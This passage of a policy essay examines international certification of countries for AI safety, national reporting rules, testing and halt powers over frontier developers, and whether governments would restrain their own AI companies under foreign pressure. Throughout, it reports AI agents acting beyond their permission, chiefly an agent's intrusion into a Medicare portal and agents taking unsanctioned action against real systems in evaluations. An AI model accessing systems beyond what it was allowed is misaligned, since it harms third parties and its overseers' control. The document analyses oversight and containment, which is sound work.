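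Downgrades have clearly changed regulators, but their effect on accidents is much harder to measure. Fatal crashes are too rare for one country's record to show much, and aircraft and pilot training improved over the same decades. Trager and colleagues attribute much of aviation's safety to the combined work of national regulators, airlines and airports rather than directly to ICAO.

### A proposal to certify countries for AI

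Trager and colleagues want to apply this model to civilian AI. They propose an International AI Organization that would set minimum standards and certify countries, not companies, for meeting them. To earn a certificate, a country would need suitable laws and the ability to enforce them.

As one possible standard, they suggest that countries require three kinds of licence:

- for developing or releasing a model trained with more than a set amount of computation, such as 10²⁴ operations
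- for companies that train models above such a threshold
- for data centres above a certain size, such as 1,000 advanced chips

A data centre would have to account for the chips it bought, report customers who were training frontier models, and refuse service to unlicensed companies. The thresholds would need regular updating, because developers have since trained many models with more than ten times the suggested amount of computation.

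National regulators would inspect their own countries' companies. Trager and colleagues prefer this partly because international inspectors could leak valuable trade secrets. Smaller countries without the necessary staff could ask the organisation to monitor their companies, but would still impose any penalties themselves.

Participating states would refuse to import goods that an uncertified country made with the help of AI, and could also refuse to export advanced chips and models to that country. The strongest version would make these restrictions a condition of certification, so a country that kept trading freely with an uncertified one would risk losing its own certificate.

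This last rule is meant to solve a common problem with sanctions, which are often weak because each country would rather let others punish a violator. Restrictions would apply automatically, and governments would have to cooperate to avoid them. Trager and colleagues cite research finding that treaties with trade or financial enforcement are more likely to achieve their aims, but they acknowledge that the departure of one important market could set off a chain of exits.

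The import ban may be the least practical part. Customs officers can identify a fish or an aircraft, but they can't tell which AI model helped design a pump or write an advertisement. So many companies now use AI that a strict ban on American AI in supply chains would cover a large share of world trade, and few would believe a threat to impose it. A ban on selling access to the models would be narrower and easier to enforce, but it would do little about models whose weights anyone can download.

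The standards would also have to cover developers' internal experiments. None of the three licences would clearly have covered the research task that led OpenAI's agent into the Medicare portal. The penalty could still apply to such work, even though internal experiments earn a developer nothing abroad, because the developer would lose foreign sales if its home state lost certification for failing to supervise internal agents.

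### What happened in 2025 and 2026

No government had set up such an organisation by the end of 2026. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and an annual dialogue between governments. Neither can certify a country or restrict its trade.

A short-lived US rule from January 2025 on exporting model weights came closer to part of the idea. It also sorted countries into three groups for buying advanced chips. Eighteen close allies could buy them fairly freely, most other countries faced limits, and rivals such as China remained largely cut off. But the groups mainly reflected alliances and the risk that chips would reach a rival, rather than how well governments supervised their developers.

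The EU ties market access to AI safety by putting pressure on companies directly, whatever their home states do. Its AI Act has placed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and it allows the Commission to restrict a model or remove it from the EU market. Trager and colleagues had expected leading states to adopt their own licensing in the coming years, but the United States still has no federal licensing system that an international body could certify.

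### Would grading move the United States or China?

The countries that most need to supervise frontier developers are also the hardest to penalise. Lagarda and Verastegui found that the fall in inflows after a listing was concentrated in emerging and developing economies. Kida and Paetzold left China out of their sample because of its size and other unusual features. Insight Threat Intelligence's *Greylisted and Red Flags* counted only three places from the Global North on the FATF's lists in 2025: Bulgaria, Monaco and the British Virgin Islands. In October 2026 the FATF removed Bulgaria and Monaco from the grey list and warned Vietnam for slow reform (Ghosh and Strohecker 2026, *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'*). The EU did not give China a fishing card in the first fifteen years of its system, although China has the world's largest distant-water fleet.

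FATF evaluators visited the United States in March 2026 (FATF, 2026). On 11 August, the US Treasury announced that it was permanently ending the requirement for American companies to report their real owners (Morrison Foerster, *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly*, 2026). Banks had hoped to use that information to check their customers (Sanneh, *Beneficial ownership regime's demise removes tool for banks*, 2026). The FATF then gave the United States a low rating for ownership transparency and put it under "enhanced follow-up" (Pycraft, *FATF US evaluation 2026*, 2026), which means more frequent reporting but is not grey-listing.

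The prospect of a bad grade evidently did not stop the United States from weakening its rules during an evaluation. It also has influence over its own treatment, because it is a member of the FATF, which decides by consensus. An AI organisation would have a similar problem. Trager and colleagues suggest reserving board seats for the states with the most advanced AI, partly so that they will take part, but this would give more influence over the checks to the governments that most need them.

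#### Large markets

The Boeing 737 MAX shows that foreign regulators can sometimes force an American company to change a product. After the plane's second fatal crash, in March 2019, China grounded it the next day and the EU a day later, while the FAA still considered it safe. The FAA grounded it on 13 March. Boeing then had to satisfy foreign regulators separately before airlines in their countries could fly the plane again, and in December 2020 Congress tightened the FAA's oversight of manufacturers. Foreign pressure was only part of the reason for these changes, because the crashes had killed 346 people and caused outrage in the United States too.

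A group of large markets could use similar leverage over AI developers, and the companies might then press Washington for a system that foreign governments would accept. But a ban would deprive local companies of tools they rely on, and an airline can switch to another aircraft more easily than a country can replace the best AI systems. The United States could also retaliate. In August 2025 President Donald Trump threatened tariffs and chip export restrictions against countries whose digital rules he said discriminated against American technology companies.

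#### Restrictions between the two powers

The United States and China could also grade each other, and each has shown that it can hurt the other economically. In October 2025 China announced broad controls on exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. Within weeks the two governments agreed a truce in which China suspended the new controls for a year and the United States suspended a rule that had extended its export restrictions to thousands of companies. This mutual pressure changed government policy quickly, but the change was to suspend trade restrictions, which is far easier than supervising developers for years.

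Threatening to cut off market access gives less leverage when the markets are already partly closed. Leading American developers do not offer their models in China, and the United States has long restricted chip sales there. Certification would therefore have to work as a reward, with chips as the main prize. Trager and colleagues expect certification to be necessary but not sufficient for access to chips, because export controls also serve other purposes. If China could meet every safety standard and still be refused chips for military reasons, it would have little reason to try. In 2025 Chinese officials also discouraged companies from buying some of the Nvidia chips that the United States allowed, which suggests that even this reward has limits.

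#### Chip suppliers

Neither power makes advanced AI chips by itself. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of them, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build, and South Korean companies make much of the memory. If the governments of Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea acted together, they could slow any developer's expansion, including an American one.

So far they have mostly acted with the United States. The Dutch government has blocked sales of ASML's most advanced machines to China since 2019, under American pressure. Taiwan depends on American weapons for its defence, so cutting off American companies over an AI safety rating would be an enormous risk. This leverage is therefore much more useful to a coalition that includes the United States than to one that wants to discipline it.

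#### A more limited use

Even if certification changed neither power's policy, it might make it harder for developers to escape to countries with lax rules. Tankers that lost one flag could usually find another, partly because no common standard applied to every registry. If the United States and China both refused chips and market access to uncertified countries, a developer would gain little by moving to one. Both powers would have to enforce a standard they had also accepted for themselves.

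## Do governments have the information, powers and staff to control AI developers?

To earn a safety certificate of the kind Trager and colleagues propose, a country's government would have to be able to find out what its developers were doing and make them change it. Most frontier developers are in the United States or China. The European Union has the most detailed law on their models, but no company based in the EU has trained a model of the largest size.

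*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined the rules in 20 places without a frontier developer, counting the EU as one. Only 22 per cent of the provisions identified were in binding law. Outside the EU, none required a developer to evaluate its model, and almost none of the public bodies that test models could act on the results.

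### What must developers report?

No federal law written for AI requires American developers to report on their frontier models. A 2023 executive order made them report training runs above a set amount of computation, but a new administration revoked it in January 2025, as Ansari (2026) recounts in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*.

State law fills part of the gap. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and puts extra duties on large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office within 15 days of discovering it, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law also covers models that a company uses only internally, and large developers must send the state a summary of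 any assessment they make of catastrophic risks from internal use, by default every three months.

The Medicare intrusion would probably not have counted as a critical safety incident. The definition includes a loss of control that injures someone, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that increases catastrophic risk. Nothing suggests that the agent in the Medicare portal injured anyone or deceived its developer in that way. Even if the incident had qualified, the 15 days would have begun only when OpenAI discovered it, and the report would have gone to California officials, not to the US or Australian government. New York's RAISE Act will set a 72-hour deadline, but it does not take effect until 1 January 2027.

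Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed, or will pass, 10²⁵ operations. The Act presumes that such a model poses systemic risk, and its developer must report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice turns that phrase into deadlines:

- two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure
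- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of a model's weights
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for other serious harm

Most of the leading American developers signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI in 2025, though Meta refused. The code asks them to assess risks during development and after release. But the EU AI Act mainly covers models on the EU market and exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, so it would largely not cover a model that a company never meant to release.

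China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI cover services offered to the public in mainland China and expressly exclude companies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, correct the model and tell the authorities. Separate rules, in force since November 2025, give many network operators four hours to report a significant cybersecurity incident. These rules mainly concern damage to an operator's own systems, so they are poorly suited to cases where a company's AI agent breaks into someone else's.

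An internal agent could therefore break into a foreign server without clearly triggering the AI reporting rules in any of the three, if it did little damage. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison of the Californian and European laws, which found that neither requires reports of near misses or provides a way to add up related incidents that are each too small to report. Reports of those small incidents would warn a home state before a serious crossing.

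### Can officials check what developers tell them?

According to Ansari, the American, European and British approaches have all relied on developers' own figures for computing power, with no independent technical way to check them. Japan's export officials had a similar problem in the 1980s, when they approved the sale of Toshiba Machine's milling machines based on false paperwork.

Ansari assesses 20 ways of using hardware to oversee AI, some of which are available now. Cloud companies already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long, and software trained on this kind of data has identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model. But nobody has systematically tested the method against a customer trying to disguise a training run, and cloud records do not cover a developer's own data centres. Electricity meters can reveal a large data centre but cannot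 distinguish AI training from other uses, such as climate simulation.

A tamper-resistant meter inside each chip would give better evidence. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop one, and that the meters would take another four years to become widespread. If the companies started at the end of 2026, the meters would be widespread sometime between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

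Methods that measure computation are more useful for detecting a forbidden training run than a misbehaving agent. An agent breaking into a server would use a tiny fraction of the computing power needed to train a frontier model, so its activity would not stand out. To find it, officials would need the developer's logs or would have to test the model themselves.

Government testing can find problems in AI systems. Schwab and colleagues report that Britain's AI Security Institute recorded nineteen cases of agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems or people across ten evaluation runs. But the institute tests models before release by agreement with developers, and no statute lets it require them to submit to testing.

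The United States has a similar arrangement under an executive order of 2 June 2026, which asks developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, 2026). The White House finalised a testing framework in August but had still not published it on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). A foreign government deciding whether to punish the United States could not have used the unpublished framework to judge whether American oversight was adequate.

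### What does the law let each government do?

*Architecture Without an Architect* (Chesterman, 2026) argues that states have strong powers over markets, infrastructure and companies in general, while a few companies decide what AI to build, how fast, and with what safeguards. The table compares governments' powers under laws written for AI or regularly applied to it.

| | US federal government | California | European Union | China |
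|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Order a test** | No; developers may volunteer | No | Yes, with access to the model and its source code | Yes, before a public launch |
| **Stop a training run** | No | No | Not expressly | Not expressly |
| **Withdraw a model** | Only indirectly, through export controls | No | Yes, from the EU market | Yes, by suspending the service |
| **Impose a fine** | No fine specific to AI safety | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) for the worst cybersecurity offences |

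#### European Union

Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model. If these are not enough, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. Under Article 93, it can then require the developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The developer can challenge a fine in the EU's Court of Justice.

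The Commission could begin enforcing these rules only in August 2026, a year after the duties took effect. Its strongest remedy is to remove a model from the European market, which would have little effect on a model that an American company trained in Texas for its own use.

The maximum fine can also lag far behind a company's growth, because it depends on turnover in the previous financial year. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Fortune, 2026) reported that Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Three per cent of annual revenue would be about $168 million at the 2025 rate and $2 billion at the 2026 rate. In the earlier invented example, a regulator that caught four out of five careless developers needed a fine of $750 million to make precautions worthwhile. The European maximum could be well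 above or well below that amount, depending on which year's turnover counted.

California's maximum fine is far too low by the same measure. Anthropic took in $1 million in less than eight minutes that quarter.

#### China

Article 17 of China's interim measures requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing for services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice covers public chatbots. Officials call the process filing, not licensing, but a company cannot lawfully launch such a service without completing it, so it works much like a licence. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet regulator, said 346 generative AI services had completed the process by the end of March 2025.

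Inspectors can also require a provider to give them technical help and explain its training data and algorithms. The authorities can suspend the service if the provider refuses to correct a violation or if the violation is serious.

The filing process mainly checks the content of a model's answers. Under a 2024 technical standard on generative AI, companies should test a model with at least 1,000 questions from a test bank, and at least 90 per cent of its answers must be acceptable. The listed risks include subversion, discrimination and false information. A model that is very good at breaking into computers could still pass. China therefore has an effective way to keep a product from the public, but would have to adapt it to enforce a red line on hacking or self-copying.

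The authorities can also use powers outside the AI rules, as they did when they reviewed the sale of Manus and convicted He Jiankui under a general law on medical practice. A Chinese developer that received an informal order to stop would have little chance of overturning it in court. It is less certain that officials would learn of an internal project early enough to give the order.

### Export controls as an off switch

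The executive order of 2 June did not give the American government authority to approve or block a launch, as Tech Times noted in *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). Ten days later, the Commerce Department effectively took two models off the market.

Anthropic announced two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered it to suspend access to them for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees (Chen, 2026, *Anthropic is complying with a government order*). The department used an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it needs an export licence. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* explains that the department relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which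 lets the government impose interim controls on emerging technologies.

American export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner in California as an export. When the U.S. government ordered Anthropic to halt foreign access to two of its AI models, the company disabled both for all customers (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*), presumably because it could not quickly separate Americans from everyone else. Anthropic obeyed even though it disputed the government's reasons. It said the order gave no specific details of the national security concern, according to a Reuters report carried by Deccan Chronicle (2026, *US Orders Anthropic To Halt Foreign Access*).

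The Commerce Department withdrew the requirement on 30 June, after 18 days, as Cybersecurity News reported in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

This is the best evidence that Washington could pass foreign pressure on to developers quickly if it wanted to. One letter stopped public access to a leading developer's newest models, without new legislation or a trial beforehand. The company's own foreign staff lost access too. But the letter worked because Anthropic was selling the models to people around the world. If a company kept a dangerous model to itself and only American staff used it, the government might have no export to control.

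It is also unclear how the government judged the danger. In Congress, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export control bureau, would neither confirm nor deny a newspaper report that Amazon's chief executive had complained about the models' safeguards before the letter went out. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call", according to S&P Global, and that another part of the department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), was responsible for assessing the risks. The bureau with the power to stop a model therefore depends on a different office for the technical judgement.

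The administration then applied pressure less formally. In June it asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with access approved one customer at a time, as Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*. By July it was deciding which organisations could use the newest models, according to two people familiar with the matter quoted in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report. A White House official denied that the administration approves private releases. Companies that have just seen a competitor lose its best products for 18 days have good reason to agree to a request, so the government may need its formal powers less often than the law suggests.

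### What the courts allowed against Anthropic

The Pentagon used a different power to press Anthropic, for nearly the opposite purpose. Anthropic had sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk. Congress created such designations to keep untrustworthy suppliers out of government systems, for example because a foreign rival might tamper with their products, and not to settle disputes about AI safety.

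The designation rested on two laws. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that the designation under one law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the designation under the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported, and the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

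Every developer can influence its own models. If that is enough to make a supplier risky, the appeals court's reasoning could let the government threaten many developers with the loss of federal business. Under the Californian ruling, however, officials may not use this power to punish a company for what it says. A home state that wanted to pass on foreign pressure would therefore be on firmer legal ground penalising a developer for something it had done, such as failing to contain an agent, than for criticising government policy.

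The designation had not made Anthropic give in by the autumn. A company can survive the loss of government customers if it has enough others, as Anthropic evidently did. Procurement powers would have even less effect on a developer that did not sell to the government. The export order secured compliance almost at once because it made continued service illegal.

### The White House accord

The closest thing to a federal safety regime is a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred name for all AI.) OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed it (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*), though the White House now lists xAI's owner, SpaceX, instead. The accord covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump,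 Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

It originally had no deadlines, but the companies agreed to some on 3 December at a meeting with the administration's AI task force. According to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company has until 31 December 2026 to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and to announce how it will introduce internal controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and it "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

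The controls are meant partly to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". That wording fits the Medicare intrusion better than anything in California's law, and it applies whether or not anyone is injured or the model has been released. If the companies keep their promise, the controls would address the kind of accidental intrusion that existing reporting rules miss.

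But each company hires its own auditor, and the government has no penalty for companies that break the accord. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A threatening state could check in January whether the six companies had hired auditors, but it would learn much less about whether their agents had become safer.

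### Three proposals in Congress

By early December 2026, no AI bill before Congress had become a law regulating frontier developers. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three most serious proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

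Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive proposal and contains no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this requirement would in effect formalise what the administration already does. Both bills would leave testing to independent organisations.

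The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would go further by placing government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal use as well as before release. Officials could then examine a model like the one behind the Medicare intrusion before researchers gave it real tasks. They could also require companies to stay within limits on how fast capabilities grow and to maintain meaningful human oversight. The draft would also make developers liable when their models took unintended actions against third parties.

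The draft's most useful provision for a government under foreign threat may be the power to issue emergency halt orders, which the commerce secretary would get almost immediately. Most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed the draft in January 2027, the evaluators might not arrive until July 2028. Until then, the secretary could stop a project but would rely largely on the developer or a leak to learn that it needed to be stopped.

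### Staff and money

Evaluators are expensive, and the public bodies that test or supervise AI models have small budgets compared with AI developers. Anthropic's revenue averaged about $185 million a day in the third quarter. The table shows roughly how long the company took to bring in revenue equal to each body's budget.

| Body | Budget | Equivalent in Anthropic's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI | Up to $10 million from Congress for 2024 | 80 minutes |
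| EU AI Office | About €46.5 million to start | 7 hours |
| UK AI Security Institute | About £66 million a year | Half a day |

The American figure is from before the institute became CAISI, and the European one is initial funding, so the table only indicates the scale. If each employee cost $250,000 a year, including equipment and office space, $10 million would pay for 40 people. Placing ten evaluators in each of the six companies that signed the accord would take 60 people.

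The British institute has more than 100 technical staff but no legal power over the companies. The EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models, had more than 125 staff in 2025, though many worked on other tasks, such as funding research and promoting AI in industry. The Commission has also sought contractors for about €9 million of technical help with testing models for dangerous capabilities.

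A regulator needs enough experts to recognise a weak audit, but its staff need not match the company's in size or skill. Aviation inspectors do not build airliners, and a small team with full access to a developer's logs could learn more than a large one working from published reports. Companies can pay for some of the work, as they would under the accord. India's aviation regulator made up its shortage of inspectors in little more than a year, but AI regulators would have to recruit from a much smaller group of people, whom developers can usually pay far more.

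Staff numbers matter most for continuous supervision. A few officials can draft an export order, but checking every month how several companies contain their internal agents takes a permanent organisation. By late 2026 the United States had shown that it could draft such an order, but it had not built an organisation for continuous supervision.

### How quickly can a developer stop?

An order to halt also works only if the company can carry it out. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models on 20 September 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access, and resumed on 1 October. On 18 August, it had announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, which trains models by trial and error.

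OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that since the September pause, frontier training has had no live internet access, and the company's strongest models have continually tested the containment. OpenAI also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

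No government is known to have ordered the pause, so it doesn't show how OpenAI would respond to an order it disagreed with. But after the pause, a home state could not easily tell foreign governments that halting a frontier project for a week or two was technically impossible, or that no company could bear the cost. The claim about cost would be more plausible for a year-long ban, because competitors would keep working.

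The 35-second figure also shows that the delays would come from detecting the danger and determining who can order a halt. A halt order in the first few minutes of the Medicare intrusion could have prevented most of it, but OpenAI didn't discover the intrusion until weeks later. Officials who learn of a dangerous project while it is still running would still face a delay, because no federal law written for AI yet establishes who may order a company to stop.

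## Would a threatened government use its powers against its own AI developers?

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department took two of Anthropic's models off the market with a single letter, so the US government can act against a frontier developer. But no foreign threat is known to have prompted that letter, and a threatened government might prefer to protect its companies.

### Four possible responses

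A home state that faces punishment over a crossing can pass the pressure on to the developer, absorb the punishment, deny the crossing, or retaliate against the threatening state.

A government that passes the pressure on to a developer ends the dispute by making one company bear the loss. This appeals most to leaders who already wanted the new rule, or whose developer is too small to matter much. Britain stopped the Laird rams, warships being built for the Confederacy, partly because its own shipowners wanted a stricter law.

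Absorbing the punishment makes sense for a large economy that can outlast the threatening state. Exports are only about 11 per cent of American GDP, so foreign tariffs hurt particular industries far more than the country as a whole. The government can compensate those industries. When China and other countries retaliated against American tariffs in 2018 with tariffs on American crops, the administration promised farmers up to $28 billion over two years and kept most of its own tariffs.

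Denial is the easiest response. A government can say that criminals had stolen access to the model, or admit the intrusion but dispute that it violated the red line. Libya, for example, said that its poison gas plant made medicines. With AI, the proof is usually on the developer's servers, where foreign investigators cannot look. But a company that confesses, as OpenAI did to Australia, makes denial much harder. A government that expected to deny violations would therefore have a reason to discourage its developers from reporting them.

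Retaliation appeals to a strong state because it makes punishment more expensive for the other side and discourages third countries from joining in. In the earlier example, a threatening state that stood to gain $60 billion from restored cooperation could credibly maintain sanctions for six months if they cost it $10 billion a month. If retaliation cost it another $10 billion a month, it could credibly maintain them for only three months.

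Governments can also combine these responses, for instance by refusing a demand in public while quietly telling the developer to comply. Lord Russell always denied that American threats had influenced him. A threatening state would therefore learn more from the developer's subsequent actions than from ministers' statements.

### Rivalry with another AI power

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out the case for racing before arguing against it. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches the most competent humans at every kind of thinking. If the first country to build it could dominate all the others, each government would have two priorities, to avoid slowing its own developers with rules and to try to slow its competitor's. Passing foreign pressure on to its own developers would conflict with the first.

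They illustrate this view with a prisoner's dilemma between two countries:

- If neither races, each gets 3.
- If both race, each gets 2.
- If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0.

Each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. The numbers only rank the outcomes.

Taken at face value, the numbers mean that a country gains 1 point by racing if its rival holds back and 2 if its rival races. A foreign penalty worth more than 2 points would make restraint the better choice in both cases. A penalty worth between 1 and 2 would work only if the country expected its rival to hold back. A coalition that threatened both the United States and China might therefore succeed with a milder penalty than one that threatened only one of them, as long as each country could check that the other was complying.

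Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject the assumptions behind this view. They argue that racing to build AGI increases catastrophic risks, including loss of control and preventive war, for the winner too, and that the first country to build it might not be able to dominate the rest. A country also cannot be certain its rival will race, and its own behaviour affects whether the rival does.

The race is also a better excuse for resisting some red lines than others. A country could lose its lead by banning a whole type of training, but requiring developers to log and contain their internal agents would slow them much less.

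American policy in November 2026 nevertheless fitted both of the racing view's priorities. President Trump told foreign leaders that he opposed robust regulation, days after his administration moved to stop data centres in several countries from giving Chinese companies remote access to advanced chips, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026). In an interview that month he said he did not want rules to leave the United States far behind China, which he said had no such restrictions (Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026)). China does regulate AI, and its companies cannot lawfully launch a public chatbot without a security assessment. A leader who believes China has no such restrictions will overestimate how far American rules would set the United States back.

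### Investment and defence contracts

AI has become a large part of American investment. The economist Jason Furman calculated that information-processing equipment and software made up about 4 per cent of US GDP in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92 per cent of its growth. The 92 per cent figure overstates how much growth would have been lost without the AI boom, because the US imports many of the chips and servers, and some of the money would have been spent on other things. A president worried about the next quarter's growth might still hesitate to order a halt to AI development.

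Share prices give quicker feedback. American stocks slipped on Monday 14 September 2026 on the prospect that companies would build fewer data centres, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, spent the weekend calling for slower AI development. *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (ABC News, 2026) describes only a modest fall, but that fall followed an essay by one company's head, and a government order could cause a larger one. Anthropic's record listing in November, worth $81.3 billion according to Business Standard, increased the number of investors who would lose money if Washington restrained the company.

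The armed forces also have a stake in AI developers' work. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Officers who use a model want it to keep working and improving, so they would probably resist a halt that interrupted its service or development. But having four suppliers makes the Pentagon less dependent on any one of them. Its designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk also shows that it will punish a supplier over its own demands, though it would have less reason to punish one over a foreign government's demands.

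### Which rules does the industry want?

The AI industry is divided in its lobbying on regulation. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict rules, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers who included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Anthropic later gave $20 million to a group that supports regulation. Companies can also use the rivalry with China for their own purposes. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite OpenAI's argument that certain rules, such as those on training with copyrighted material, would harm America's chances in the race.

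Wealthy companies and investors do not always get the policies they support. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state-level AI rules from a budget bill, although several large technology companies and investors had supported the ban.

By September 2026 some developers were publicly asking for more oversight. Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk all supported slower AI development or a larger role for government. Altman wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness" and asked for the government's help with international coordination. Trump replied that no industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them.

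On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Its details show more clearly what the company would accept. Evaluators would not need a licence, and the bill would override some state laws, though Anthropic said it would rewrite the state-law provision because the wording was "not precise enough". Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one before Congress, according to The Next Web.

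The provision on blocking models would matter most to a foreign government. Officials could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and an intrusion like the one at Medicare would fall far short of that standard. If Congress passed such a law, a president could truthfully tell an angry ally that the law gave him no power to stop the model responsible. A developer can therefore support regulation in general and still help write a law that makes foreign pressure harder to pass on.

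### How Washington has reacted to foreign regulators

Since 2025 the US government has repeatedly threatened countries that tax, fine or regulate American technology companies. In a February 2025 memorandum, Trump told officials to consider tariffs in response to what he called foreign extortion. In June he broke off trade talks with Canada over its digital services tax, which fell mainly on large American companies. Canada dropped the tax two days later, hours before the first payments were due. In December the State Department imposed an entry ban on Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had helped create the EU's rules for online platforms.

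The threats continued in 2026. Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs* reports that Trump threatened a 100% tariff on EU countries planning new digital services taxes. On 21 July a group of American lawmakers urged Trump to investigate two European technology laws under Section 301, a trade law that allows tariffs in response to unfair foreign practices (Stanciuc, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*, 2026).

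Three days later Trump announced such an investigation, after the EU had fined Google €890 million under its Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large platforms. *Trump orders 301 investigation into EU over Google's €890m fine* (Ingham, 2026) reports that he was also considering a tariff. AFP's *Trump says EU to pay 'very big price' for Google fine* reports his promise that Europe would pay a "very big price". The fine, about $1 billion, is small for Google, so the US seems to have reacted more to discourage further penalties than to recover the money.

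Washington's threats may lose some of their effect if it makes them too often. Bloomberg's *Trump vows fresh tariffs on EU* (2026) notes that shortly before the July threat, Trump had announced tariffs of 10 per cent or more on imports from about 60 countries. A country that expects American tariffs anyway has less to lose by fining an American company.

None of these disputes concerned an AI system that had caused harm abroad. Washington could describe a tax on Google as an attempt to take American money, but it would be harder to describe sanctions that way if they were imposed after an American AI agent had shut down a foreign hospital. Washington did not punish China or the EU for grounding the Boeing 737 MAX before American regulators did. Even so, the record makes retaliation a serious possibility, particularly against a country as dependent on American trade as Canada.

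### How has China protected its companies?

China has retaliated on behalf of its companies as well, sometimes more harshly. In December 2018 Canada arrested Meng Wanzhou, the finance chief of the Chinese technology company Huawei, at the request of the United States. China detained two Canadians nine days later and held them until September 2021, when Meng reached an agreement with American prosecutors and went home.

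In a more recent case, the Dutch government took powers over Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands, on 30 September 2025 because it feared that the owner would move production and know-how abroad. China quickly blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, and carmakers around the world began to run short of simple but essential chips. The Dutch government suspended its order on 19 November, after talks with Beijing.

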